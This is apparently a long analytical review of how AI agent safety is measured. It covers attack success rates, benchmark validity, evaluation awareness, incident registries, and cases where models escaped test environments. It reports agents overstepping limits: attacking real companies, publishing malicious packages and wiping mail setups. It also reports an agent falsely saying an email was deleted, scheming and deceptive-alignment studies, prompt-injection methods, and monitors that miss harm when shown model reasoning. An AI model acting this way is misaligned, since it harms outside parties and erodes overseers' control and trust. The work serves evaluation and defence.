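Two teams could test the same assistant, and one could report a leak while the other reports none, just because the first tried more often. An attack success rate from a search means little unless the team also reports the number of attempts and whether the rate is per attempt or per goal. If a team makes 50 attempts at each of 100 goals, and each attempt has a 2 percent chance of success, it could accurately report a success rate of about 2 percent per attempt or about 64 percent per goal.

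Real attempts are seldom independent. If one of 50 wordings of the stranger's email always works and the rest never do, the average success rate is again 2 percent. An attacker who picks one wording at random and sends it 50 times has a 2 percent chance of succeeding, but one who tries every wording is certain to succeed. An adaptive attacker may also improve with each failure, so that the fortieth attempt has a much better chance than the first.

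Outside the laboratory, the number of attempts an attacker gets depends partly on the defender. If each email has a 2 percent chance of success and the company blocks the stranger after three suspicious emails, the stranger has about a 6 percent chance of succeeding. But the stranger may not need to persist with one company, since sending one email to each of 1,000 companies with the same assistant would yield about 20 stolen files on average.

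Money limits testers too. Sacra's *Garak Pressures Promptfoo's Free Tier* reports that Promptfoo's free plan allows 10,000 red-team probes a month. If each probe is one attempt, that is enough for 50 attempts at each of 200 goals. Access is another limit. An attacker who can only send email has fewer options than one who can publish a skill that the assistant installs, and the results for GPT-5.4 suggest that this difference can matter a great deal.

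### When the search finds nothing

If 50 independent attacks all fail, the 95 percent confidence interval for the attack success rate runs from 0 to about 7 percent. An assistant with a true rate of 2 percent would withstand all 50 attacks 36 percent of the time. The interval applies only to attacks like those the tester tried.

The attacker may also have been weak. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, many established models refuse to write attacks, and the quality of the attacks varies with the model the tester chooses. A refusal could be recorded as a failed attack, making the office assistant look safer than it is. Ghosh and colleagues warn that attacks that don't fit the application also give a false impression of robustness, because they are unlikely to succeed.

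One way to check is to run the same search against a copy of the assistant the team has deliberately made easy to fool. If the search can't get the file out of that copy either, its failure against the real assistant is no evidence of safety. If it succeeds quickly against the copy but fails after several hundred varied attempts against the real assistant, the company knows that this kind of attacker would need more effort than that, but not how much more.

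## Whether safety tests agree and measure what they claim

A company choosing a model for its office assistant may find that different models do best on different safety tests. One of the tests could be faulty, or the tests could be measuring different things. This is a question of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what people take its score to show.

### What 40 benchmarks have in common

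Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, classified 40 benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026.

| Feature | Number of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Environment | 34 sandboxed, 4 in containers, 1 live, 1 with tools played by a model |
| Source of danger | 13 planted content, 9 other agents, 8 incentives or the structure of the task, 6 the agent's own tendencies, 4 harmful users |
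| Scorer | 28 rules or state checks, 7 a model as judge, 4 a mixture, 1 human-written rubrics |
| Usefulness | 24 don't measure it, 12 report it separately, 3 combine it with safety, 1 tests for needless refusals |

"Sandboxed" here covers any isolated environment with working tool interfaces, including imitation tools, while the container group runs real tools. The distinction is not always clear. The survey puts AgentDojo in the container group, but in the version that the UK AI Security Institute maintains, only one of the five workplaces needs a container. So the number of benchmarks with containers or live systems may be four instead of five.

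The 24 benchmarks that don't measure usefulness can miss how much a safety measure reduces it. *CT0* (2026) tested several guards, which are programs that screen what an agent does, on 32 of AgentDojo's tasks. Without a guard, attacks succeeded in 16 of 64 runs, and the agent completed 23 of the 32 tasks when nobody attacked it. Two of the guards were about equally good at stopping attacks, cutting the successful ones to 4 and 2, but the agent completed only 13 tasks with the first guard and 22 with the second.

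None of the 40 benchmarks focuses mainly on robustness. An assistant that ignores the stranger's email but obeys a paraphrase of it could therefore score well on most of them.

### Twelve models on four benchmarks

Li, Fung and colleagues also compared 12 models on four benchmarks. AgentHarm tests how agents respond to harmful users, and AgentDojo and InjecAgent test how they respond to planted instructions. ODCV-Bench has 40 scenarios in which an agent is under pressure to meet a target and can do so by breaking a rule. The table gives the published unsafe rates for five of the models.

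| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10% | 50% | 0% | 39% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |

The survey summarizes the agreement between the four rankings with Kendall's W. To calculate it, one adds up each model's ranks across the tests. If *m* tests rank *n* models, and *S* is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total and the average total, then

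W = 12*S* / (*m*²(*n*³ − *n*)).

W measures how closely the benchmarks agree in ranking the models. It is 1 if every benchmark gives the same order, and 0 if good and bad ranks cancel so that every model has the same rank total. The published W is 0.10, based on the 11 models that completed all four benchmarks. Four random rankings would give an average W of 0.25, and a W of at least 0.10 about 94 percent of the time. A W of 0.10 also implies an average rank correlation of about −0.2 between pairs of benchmarks, on a scale from −1 (reverse order) to +1 (same order). Li, Fung and colleagues conclude that the choice of benchmark can reverse a verdict on which model is safer.

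One reason to doubt the number is that 10 of the 11 models scored zero on InjecAgent, so the test hardly ranks them.

The other is that the AgentDojo column may show the share of attacks resisted as the share that succeeded. As printed, all of the roughly 250 attacks worked on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But in the AgentCanary tests, the published wording that AgentDojo normally uses never led GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 to an unsafe outcome. The UK AI Security Institute measured success rates of 8.5 and 31.4 percent on two much older models. Even attacks that Chen and colleagues developed by search succeeded only 9.5 to 12.5 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 on a set of legal tasks, and 58 to 59 percent against GPT-5.4.

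Li, Fung and colleagues explain the 100 percent rates by saying that highly capable agents follow all instructions, including planted ones. They point out that the models rank similarly in AgentDojo's different workplaces, but the models would also rank similarly if the column were reversed. Using the rounded scores in the published table, and without correcting for ties, W is about 0.15 as printed and about 0.45 with the column reversed. About half of the agreement in the reversed version comes from Grok 4.20, which would then be the least safe of the 11 models on all four tests. The released result files should make it possible to determine whether the column is reversed. Until someone checks them, the 0.10 is weak evidence that the tests disagree.

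### Eighteen models and a trade-off that vanished

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Safety, or Just Capability?* They ran four benchmarks, using each benchmark's official code, on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Eighteen models completed R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm. Unlike the other two, R-Judge only has the model judge records of past runs. In the table, higher scores are safer.

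| Model | R-Judge: harmless records recognised | InjecAgent: attacks resisted | AgentHarm: safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4% | 32% | 89% |
| o3-mini | 97% | 87% | 77% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 79% | 94% | 42% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61% | 89% | 31% |
| Mistral-Large | 50% | 81% | 24% |

Of the 18 models, o3-mini ranks first on R-Judge, GPT-4.1-nano on InjecAgent and Llama-3.1-8B on AgentHarm. The models' order on each test hardly changed when Wang and colleagues resampled its items, so the tests' disagreement probably doesn't come from having too few items. But they ran each model only once per benchmark, so they can't say how much a second run would differ.

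Across 18 models, the ability to recognise harmless records had almost no correlation with performance on AgentHarm (rank correlation +0.02). Early in the project, with only seven models, the correlation was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off. This could have been explained by suspicious models seeing danger in harmless records and also refusing more often.

Seven models are too few for this kind of claim. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Leaving out one developer's models can move even the +0.02 to anywhere from −0.22 to +0.39. The strongest correlation in the 12-model survey, −0.53 between AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench, needs the same caution, and it would become positive if the AgentDojo column is reversed.

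### How answering "unsafe" every time scores 0.690

R-Judge's main score can also mislead without any comparison between tests. The score is F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the records called unsafe that really are unsafe, and recall is the share of the unsafe records that the model finds. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a model answers "unsafe" to everything without reading it. It finds all the unsafe records, so its recall is 1. Its precision is simply the share of records that are unsafe, *p*. Therefore

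F1 = 2*p* / (1 + *p*).

In the version that Wang and colleagues used, 301 of 571 records are unsafe, so labelling every record unsafe gives an F1 score of 0.690. Five of the 21 models with usable answers scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. o3-mini, which was the best at recognising safe records, scored only 0.702.

This happens because recognising a harmless record does not directly raise F1. If the company used a model that always answered "unsafe" to watch its office assistant, an alarm would sound on every run, and staff would soon ignore it. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on unsafe and harmless records, so that model would score 0.5, the same as guessing. If only the share of harmless records recognised were reported, a model that always answered "safe" would score 100 percent.

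### When tests should agree

Wang and colleagues don't regard the disagreement between their benchmarks as a fault. Recognising danger in a record, ignoring a stranger's instruction and refusing a harmful user are different behaviours, and a model can be good at one and bad at another. This is a good argument, and a low W would not by itself discredit any of the four tests in the survey, because disagreement is a problem only if the tests are supposed to measure the same thing.

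The audit contains one such pair, AgentHarm and StrongREJECT. Both measure whether a model complies with harmful requests; StrongREJECT uses forbidden prompts combined with jailbreaks. Among 19 models, the rank correlation between the two tests was +0.72 after adjustment for general knowledge. The interval is wide, from +0.17 to +0.97, but the tests seem to have something in common. AgentDojo and InjecAgent should also agree, since both concern planted instructions, but only five models completed AgentDojo in the audit, too few to tell.

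Tests of planted instructions can disagree even when they use identical text. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* tested the same hostile text in a tool's output and in its description, keeping AgentDojo's tasks and scorer the same. Moving the text reversed which model was more vulnerable in 35 of the 78 possible pairs. Attacks on Gemini-3-Flash succeeded 8.8 percent of the time through the output and 74.6 percent through the description. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 54.9 and 6.8 percent. A model's results in three workplaces correctly predicted which location would be more vulnerable in the fourth 77 percent of the time, so the reversals aren't just noise.

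Most models differed much less than these two. Testing only tool outputs understated a model's worse rate by an average of 9.1 percentage points, but the median was 1.4. A good result on hostile emails is therefore poor evidence that the office assistant would resist a hostile mail tool, and the company can't tell in advance whether its model is one with a large gap.

Test results may also depend on what the attacker asks for. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Task, Off Track* that a model may reject instructions that plainly abandon the user's request but still accept ones that keep most of a legitimate answer and make it wrong or harmful. In their example, an assistant writes a workshop announcement from some notes. An instruction to print "HACKED" is easy to recognise as foreign, but if the instruction is to change the starting time from 10 a.m. to 11, the announcement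 still looks right.

They tested seven models with attacks of this second kind, which they call near-target, and with a baseline of fixed targets, giving each attack three tries per case. Near-target attacks succeeded more often against every model, both in language tasks such as answering questions and in agent tasks. Meta-SecAlign-70B was trained specifically to resist prompt injection. On the language tasks, fixed targets worked against it 3.2 percent of the time, compared with 36.7 percent for attacks that aimed at a wrong answer and 18.4 percent for attacks that aimed at a harmful one.

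A real attacker may succeed less often, because the program that wrote the attacks saw the user's request and a correct answer, which a stranger usually wouldn't. Still, the 3.2 percent seems to measure resistance to conspicuous instructions more than to instructions in general. A stranger who can't get the office assistant to forward a file might still get it to misreport a payment deadline in its summary.

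### Choosing a model by one score

Suppose the company had to choose between Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o-mini. Llama scores better on AgentHarm, 89 to 31, and GPT-4o-mini scores better on InjecAgent, 89 to 32. Averaging the two scores hides this difference, giving 60.5 for Llama and 60 for GPT-4o-mini. The InjecAgent result matters more for an assistant that reads mail from strangers. AgentHarm would be the better guide if the main worry were employees using the assistant for fraud.

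A model's score on one test also did little to predict its other behaviour in the audit. Wang and colleagues compared scores on R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm with results from a test of fictional scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone or leak information. After they adjusted for general knowledge, the correlations were positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The study had only about a one in three chance of detecting a moderate correlation, so a real link may exist.

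A single score can therefore support a narrow claim, such as "this model, in this agent software, resisted most instructions planted in tool outputs", but not the broad claim that the model is safe. A company comparing models needs a separate score for each threat that matters to it.

### How scorers go wrong

The scores also depend on the method used to judge what happened in a run. Rules and state checks, which 28 of the 40 surveyed benchmarks use, always give the same result for the same run, but that result can be wrong. CAISI staff had to fix bugs in AgentDojo's hijacking scenarios before using them, and the US government's version, *AgentDojo-Inspect*, leaves out some tasks because of their low quality.

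A scoring rule can also count a run as safe for the wrong reason. AgentDojo counts only completed attacks, so *Render Before Reading* (2026) adds a looser count that includes attempts with wrong or missing details. In the same study, Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate of zero under its default instructions, but the traces showed that it often put off financial actions when details were missing. The researchers then told it that it had enough information to act. Stopping to ask does protect the user, unless the user simply approves, but this is a different kind of protection from recognising an attack.

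Invalid output is another source of error. On InjecAgent, Llama-3.1-8B gave valid output in only 116 of 300 cases, and its 32 percent resistance rate covers only those cases. The rate would be 12.3 percent if every invalid output counted as a successful attack and 73.7 percent if every one counted as safe. The company's choice would not change here, because GPT-4o-mini does better than Llama under each of these rules.

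A rubric lists what an agent would have to do to complete a harmful task, which allows for partial success. AgentHarm's score is the share of these criteria the agent meets, so an agent that tries to commit fraud and fails counts as safe. This may help explain why Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weakest of the 18 models on a test of scientific knowledge, ranked safest.

A model used as a judge can handle cases that no rule covers, but its error rate varies a lot with the task. R-Judge tests this skill directly and so gives a rough measure of it. Balanced accuracy among the 18 models ranged from 0.51, about the same as guessing, to 0.85, though these models are older and received no special instructions for the job. By contrast, SABER combines rules with a model, and human reviewers upheld nearly all the decisions they checked.

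Another check is to give the same runs to a second judge. When Wang and colleagues did this, the two judges' scores correlated at 0.97 for the blackmail scenarios and 0.98 for the jailbreak test. For refusals in AgentHarm the agreement was only 0.69, perhaps because an agent can refuse in words and carry on, or stop halfway. High agreement doesn't prove that the judges are right, since two models may make the same mistakes. Li, Fung and colleagues also cite a tendency of model judges to favour their own output by 5 to 7 percent. ODCV-Bench reduces this problem by using four judges and leaving out the one related to the model under test.

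A judge's small errors matter most when harm is rare. Suppose the office assistant leaks the file in 2 percent of runs, and the judge misclassifies 5 percent of the runs with a leak and 5 percent of those without. It will correctly flag 1.9 percent of all runs and wrongly flag another 4.9 percent. The measured leak rate will be 6.8 percent, more than three times the true one. People can remove the false alarms by reading the flagged runs, and they should also read a sample of the rest to estimate how many leaks the judge missed.

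A judge can detect violations only in the material it is given. According to Li, Fung and colleagues, tests with the privacy benchmark AgentLeak showed that checks of the final output missed 41.7 percent of violations in multi-agent systems, where data also leaks through shared memory and messages between agents.

Results can also depend on the prompt that asks for a verdict. *AgentAtlas* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) tested eight models on 1,342 short cases. The models had to either decide what an agent should do next (for example act, ask, refuse or get confirmation) or diagnose what had gone wrong. Removing the list of permitted labels from the prompt could substantially change the models' agreement with the expected answers, and their ranking depended on which skill was scored. A model wrote the cases and the expected answers, and no human checked a sample, so the study is better evidence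 that the problem exists than of how large it is.

### Does realism reveal more danger?

Li, Fung and colleagues claim that agents consistently behave more unsafely in more realistic environments. If so, the 34 sandboxed benchmarks make agents look safer than they are. They mainly compare OpenAgentSafety, which runs real tools in containers and reports unsafe behaviour in 50 to 86 percent of cases, with ToolEmu, which uses a model to simulate the tools and reports a rate of 23.9 percent.

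The two figures aren't comparable. The 23.9 percent is for the safest agent ToolEmu tested, while OpenAgentSafety's range covers several models and counts only tasks it classifies as vulnerable. The tasks, models and scorers all differ, and any of these differences could explain the gap. ToolEmu's false alarms would, if anything, make its environment look more dangerous than it is.

Other results in the same survey don't fit the claim. Agents tested on Agent-SafetyBench, which uses simulated environments, behaved safely only 30.4 percent of the time on average. All 12 models tested on ODCV-Bench, which runs in containers, did better. This comparison has the same flaw as the survey's own, so it doesn't show that simulation exaggerates danger either.

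Realistic environments may also make agents look either safer or more dangerous. A real website has more steps at which an attack can fail, and WASP, the one live benchmark in the survey, found that attacks often failed because the agents were incompetent. But a real shell offers more ways to do damage than a handful of imitation tools. To separate these effects, testers would have to run the same tasks, models and scorer in both a simulated and a real environment. For the office assistant, the company could build the forwarded-file case once with a simulated mailbox and once with real mail software on an isolated network.

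### Models that recognise a test

Realism also matters because a model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently. Published benchmarks contain plenty of clues that they are tests. The UK AI Security Institute's examples from AgentDojo include a bank account number that ends in repeated 12s, a website called my-website-234.com and an attacker whose goal is to send the message "Hey, how is it going?"

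Suppose the office assistant's model recognises 80 percent of test runs as tests and never forwards the file in those, but forwards it in 10 percent of the runs it treats as real. The measured leak rate would be 2 percent, while the rate in actual use would be 10 percent. More test runs would make the 2 percent estimate more precise but would not correct the error. A test can also overstate the leak rate if the model is more likely to send a confidential file when it treats the file as fake.

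An agent's awareness that it is being tested is a particular concern for tests of its own tendencies, such as whether it resists being shut down. Li, Fung and colleagues list deceptive alignment among the risks of agents, in which a model behaves well under evaluation but pursues other aims in use. A safe model and one that hides its aims would both be expected to score well on such a test, so a good score is not enough to tell them apart.

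One study in the survey, *Scheming Propensity*, suggests that these results depend heavily on the details of a test. It measured how often agents schemed, for example to preserve themselves or gain resources. Removing a single tool cut the rate from 59 to 3 percent. More oversight in the scenario sometimes raised the rate, by up to 25 percent, so models don't always behave better when they think someone is watching. Neither result shows whether the models knew they were in a test.

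Testers can search the traces for signs that a model suspects a test, since models sometimes write that a situation looks artificial. This gives only a minimum, because a model can notice a test without writing that down. A stronger check is to change the clues and keep the task. The company could run the forwarded-file case with invented names and round numbers, then again with names, dates and clutter like those in its own mailboxes. If the leak rate is higher in the second version, the first rate was probably too low. If it stays the same, either the clues made no difference or the second version still looked like a test.

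## Incident records and studies of agents in live use

Assessors can use records of real failures to find what a test suite has left out. For example, if another company's assistant emailed a confidential file to a stranger, an assessor can turn that case into a test. But public records include only the failures that someone noticed and chose to publish, and many published "incidents" are demonstrations that caused no actual harm.

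### How the Agent Incident Registry codes a case

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compiles 487 records of events involving AI agents that became public between 2022 and 5 September 2026. The researchers searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records, press reports and older incident databases, and found 602 candidates, of which 115 were duplicates.

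A case qualifies only if it has a retrievable source and a word-for-word quotation that establishes the event. Another 52 leads lacked such a source and don't count in any statistic. The case must also involve something specific to agents, such as tool use or delegated authority, which rules out ordinary jailbreaks of a chatbot. A quotation shows only that a source made a claim, and 30 of the records rest on second-hand reports. Each event gets one record, so a malicious software campaign with thousands of victims counts the same as one deleted database.

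The coding records separately who acted (for example, the agent or a person relying on its output), how the case became public, and whether there was realised harm, meaning an actual consequence for a real party.

Two cases from 2025 show why harm should be coded separately. Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database, which is realised harm. In EchoLeak, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send out data. Kumar and colleagues code EchoLeak as a demonstration because nobody has documented harm to a customer, while OWASP's top ten lists both cases as incidents. EchoLeak closely resembles the theft through the office assistant, so an assessor who cites it should say that it proves such a theft is possible but is not evidence that a company has lost a file this way.

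The table shows how strongly harm depends on the route by which a case became public.

| Route to the public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the field | 110 | 92 |
| Failure in the field without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw reported through responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| Total | 487 | 184 |

Of the 202 field cases in the first two rows, 179 involved realised harm, compared with 5 of the 285 disclosures and demonstrations. One of those five was a research demonstration in which attacker-controlled code ran on the machines of 16 people who had not agreed to take part.

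Much of this contrast comes from how people report flaws and attacks. Researchers who disclose a flaw responsibly usually do so before anyone has exploited it, while failed attacks on companies rarely make the news. The 179 out of 202 therefore doesn't mean that 89 percent of attacks in the field succeed.

One curator assigned the labels. A second person checked all 487 records but could see the existing labels, so there is no measure of how often two people working independently would agree. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer, Anaconda, sells agent-security products. Sellers of such products benefit when agents look dangerous, but the separate code for harm works against that interest because most records are coded as harmless so far. Four of the five researchers also worked on the method for testing the restaurant receptionist and the stock advisers.

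### Why 24 percent is not a failure rate

In 336 of the records, a generative system was involved and the agent itself acted. Of these, 81, or 24 percent, involved realised harm. This is a share of published cases and does not give the chance that an agent does harm, because nobody publishes how many tasks agents carried out without incident.

The 24 percent share also depends on who publishes. One independent security research site, embracethered.com, supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of which involved realised harm. Without that site the share is 31 percent, and without the ten largest sources it is 40 percent. If the site had published twice as many demonstrations, the share would have been about 20 percent, even with no change in the safety of any agent.

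Wider use can also change the share of records with realised harm. Suppose office assistants leak 1,000 files in a year, five victims publish what happened, and researchers publish 20 demonstrations. A registry would then have 25 records, 20 percent of them with realised harm. If ten times as many companies used the same assistant the next year and reported leaks just as rarely, there would be 50 published leaks and perhaps still 20 demonstrations. The share would rise to 71 percent, although each assistant was as safe as before.

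The same problem affects comparisons within the registry. Autonomy may well increase the danger, but these records aren't enough to establish that it does. The share with realised harm rises from 8 percent for assistants to 54 percent for fully autonomous agents, but 76 of the 83 records about assistants are disclosures or research demonstrations, compared with 26 of the 59 about fully autonomous agents. Among field cases alone, harm occurred in 6 of 7 records for assistants and 30 of 33 for fully autonomous agents.

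The records also can't show which safeguards work. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources contain no information about what happened to any controls, and people seldom report controls that worked. NASA's voluntary reporting system for aviation has a similar limit, since researchers can't use its reports to estimate how often incidents happen. The reports have still been useful for learning what goes wrong, and Kumar and colleagues intend their registry for the same purpose.

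### Failures that need no attacker

For example, Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, the suite that tests a model on single tool results containing an attack. They sorted its 1,054 cases by the kind of deployment each resembles: 434 office assistants, 434 browser agents and 186 coding agents. InjecAgent has no cases in the registry's nine other categories, which include MCP servers, stored memory and multi-agent systems.

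Every InjecAgent case also involves an attacker, whereas the registry includes 92 failures without one. In some of these, agents ran destructive commands or published something nobody had told them to publish. Testing an assistant only with InjecAgent would not reveal such failures.

InjecAgent was designed to test one threat, so the gap is not a criticism of it. SABER and AgentCanary already cover part of that gap by including tasks without an attack. The count of three deployments out of twelve is partly a judgement, because InjecAgent's imitation tools don't belong to any particular product. The comparison is most useful as a method that an assessor can apply to any suite, sorting its cases into the same categories to see which ones stay empty. The number of records in a category should not be treated as a measure of how much testing it deserves.

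A tester can test for failures that occur without an attacker by changing the workload, the starting data or the permissions and leaving out the hostile text. For example, the user might ask the office assistant to send a contract to "Maria" when the address book lists two Marias, one of them at a competitor. The scorer would check whether the assistant asked which one the user meant.

### Two weeks in a live laboratory

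For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on OpenClaw, four using the model Kimi K2.5 and two using Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, email account and long-term memory, as well as access to the chat service Discord. The agents could run any shell command and rewrite their own instructions. Over two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers interacted freely with them, often in the role of strangers, and tried to make them fail. The email and chat services were real, but the researchers invented and planted much of the sensitive data.

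In some of the most serious leaks, a stranger simply asked for the information, without using hidden instructions. One researcher told an agent called Ash that time was running out and requested a list of recent emails. Ash returned 124 records, mostly of messages unrelated to the researcher, and then the full text of nine of them. Another agent refused to give a stranger the social security number in an email, but when the stranger asked for the whole email, the agent sent it with the number and the owner's bank details included.

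In another case, a researcher gave Ash a secret and then asked it to delete the email containing the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so with the researcher's approval it reset its whole mail setup, then reported that the secret was gone. The owner could not use Ash's mail until he reinstalled it, and he found the email still in the mailbox on the provider's website. A scorer that relied on Ash's report would have recorded the deletion as a success.

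Agents also used up their owners' resources. A researcher told two of them to reply to each other's messages, and they kept going for at least nine days. The exchange used about 60,000 tokens, so the cost was small, but neither agent had a reason to stop. A request to monitor a file left two background programs running with no end condition. Ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each disabled one mail server.

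The longest exchange began with a real mistake by Ash, which had named six researchers in a public post without asking them. One of them complained and rejected each remedy as inadequate. Ash first offered to remove that researcher's name, then deleted all the names from its memory files and agreed to leave the server. It also said it would stop responding to other people, but reversed this after one message from its owner. Ash did refuse to delete its entire memory file, and Shapira and colleagues describe five other situations in which agents resisted, including one where an agent was asked to help forge an email.

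In one failure, the model supplier's service cut off an agent running on Kimi K2.5 with an "unknown error" when it tried to answer questions about a Hong Kong media owner's prison sentence. A company that uses an assistant to summarize news could lose part of a summary in the same way, even if nobody attacked the assistant and the company's own settings were correct.

Shapira and colleagues state that they wanted to establish that such vulnerabilities exist, and did not try to estimate how often agents fail. One clear case is enough for that, because it refutes a claim such as "the assistant shows email only to its owner", at least for that agent and those settings. The cases can't support a failure rate because the researchers were trying to cause failures, chose which ones to describe and did not run a fixed number of attempts. They also gave the agents far more freedom than a careful company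 would, and the software was unreliable. Ash might never have reset its mail if it had had a tool for deleting single emails.

The office assistant's owner can turn these cases into controlled tests. In one version, a stranger would email the assistant and ask for the social security number. In another, the stranger would ask for the whole message containing the number. Running each version 50 times would give two leak rates, and comparing them would show whether the assistant protects the information or only reacts to the words "social security number".

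### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026, tests of agents caused real incidents. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of outside organisations. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January.

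In all four incidents, a model was doing a hacking exercise that required it to find a hidden piece of text on a target machine. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but the environment, built by an outside partner, was misconfigured and left the connection open. As a result, the tests caused actual harm. In one incident, the exercise's fictional company shared its name with a real one, and the model attacked the real company and reached a database of production data. In another, a model published a malicious software package on a public repository, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it.

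In this case the environment was more real than the testers thought, though testers usually worry that an environment is not real enough. The prompt's statement about the internet could not block a connection, and it gave the model a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards it adds to its released models, to measure what the models could do without them. That left the environment's isolation as the main barrier, and nobody had checked it thoroughly. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) concludes from the OpenAI and Anthropic cases that the test environment is itself part of the security boundary.

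A correct configuration doesn't remove the risk either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, whose testers had deliberately given it internet access.

A company that tests its office assistant with a simulated mailbox faces a smaller version of the same problem. If someone has accidentally connected the simulated mail tool to the real mail server, a successful attack will send a real message. Before the first run, the tester should try emailing an outside address that the company controls from the test environment. If the email arrives, the environment isn't sealed, even if the prompt describes it as sealed.

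### How the first explanation changed

In its July report, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the models' alignment. It relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, in which they often described their surroundings as simulated. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models were also at fault. They tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and they continued with harmful actions to finish the task.

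The evidence for the revised explanation came partly from rerunning a model from chosen points in the trace. Anthropic's researchers edited Claude Mythos 5's context to make its surroundings look more clearly real. The model then acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions changed little until the evidence that they were real was unambiguous. A registry that had coded these incidents in July would have recorded the wrong cause, or at least an incomplete one. The July report came out within a week of the discovery, and many public incident reports never get a second investigation. Both accounts come from Anthropic, which in September announced an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate the incidents with access to the traces and to staff.

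A model's written reasoning can mislead software as well as people. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors over the Mythos 5 trace, the monitor flagged about 1 percent of the model's actions. With the reasoning removed, leaving only instructions, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent. Someone who uses a model to score the office assistant's traces could make the same comparison with little extra work.

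In a simulated hacking exercise that Anthropic built to resemble the incidents, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 31 percent and Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent. But the program running the exercise tried to provoke bad behaviour, and the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the setting was a simulation. The results suggest an improvement over Mythos 5, but they don't show how often any of these models would harm a real system outside the test.

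The incidents also show how much disclosure depends on someone looking for them. The earliest of the first three happened in April, but Anthropic didn't find them until July, after OpenAI's announcement prompted a search. The two affected organisations Anthropic could reach by then had noticed nothing. The first search covered 141,006 runs but missed the traces that contained the January incident. A second search of about 481 million traces found no further cases as serious.

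Even these totals don't give a failure rate. The first search found six runs in which a model attacked a real organisation, or about one in 23,500, but the total consists of runs in which Anthropic thought the model could have obtained internet access, whether or not a connection was open. The rate should be calculated only from runs in which the connection was open and the model had trouble reaching its intended target. There were surely far fewer of these, so the risk under those conditions was higher.

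Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) adds milder cases from October, which the company says had minimal effects. They include a model submitting a sensitive form on a real website and models working around restrictions to get data. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic withheld the names and some details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in the sites. That is reasonable, but it gives outsiders less information for building tests.

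### Judging in hindsight what would have helped

In *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) reviewed 52 public incidents from March 2016 to January 2026 to assess whether safeguards around the model could have prevented them. They judged that working safeguards, such as permission checks, sandboxes and output filters, would have fully prevented 40 of the incidents and limited the damage in 11. They attributed only one incident mainly to the model's own goals.

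The judgement is plausible for many individual cases. A rule requiring human approval before an agent could delete a live database would have stopped Replit's agent, if the human had refused. But it is easy to name such a rule after learning which command did the damage. Replit's developers had to choose their rules in advance, and those rules had to cover everything else the agent might do.

The count also makes no allowance for safeguards that fail, such as a filter that misses the attack or a user who approves every request without reading it, or for the legitimate work that a safeguard would block. In MATRA's example, turning on a sandbox did not prevent the theft of customer records, because the agent could still send them out by email. The list of incidents also leaves out every attack that a safeguard stopped, and it includes chatbots such as Microsoft's Tay from 2016, which is a poor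 guide to an agent with tools. Ng and colleagues are arguing for safeguards of this kind. They present the 40 cases as a recurring pattern and don't claim to prove the cause of each incident.

A model's behaviour may still matter in an incident counted as preventable. Sealing the test environment would have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents, so a reviewer could fairly code them as preventable. But the models also ignored signs that they were attacking real organisations.

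Ng and colleagues' second collection is more practical. It contains 31 undisputed cases in which a model or agent presented its work as correct or complete when it wasn't, as Ash did with the deleted email. They propose that the surrounding software should accept a task as finished only when it can check evidence, such as a passing test or a record from an outside system. They found such a check documented in only two of the 12 agent systems they examined. For the office assistant, the software could confirm from the mail server that a message had gone to the right person before the assistant reported it as sent. This would catch a false report, but preventing a wrong message would require a check before sending.

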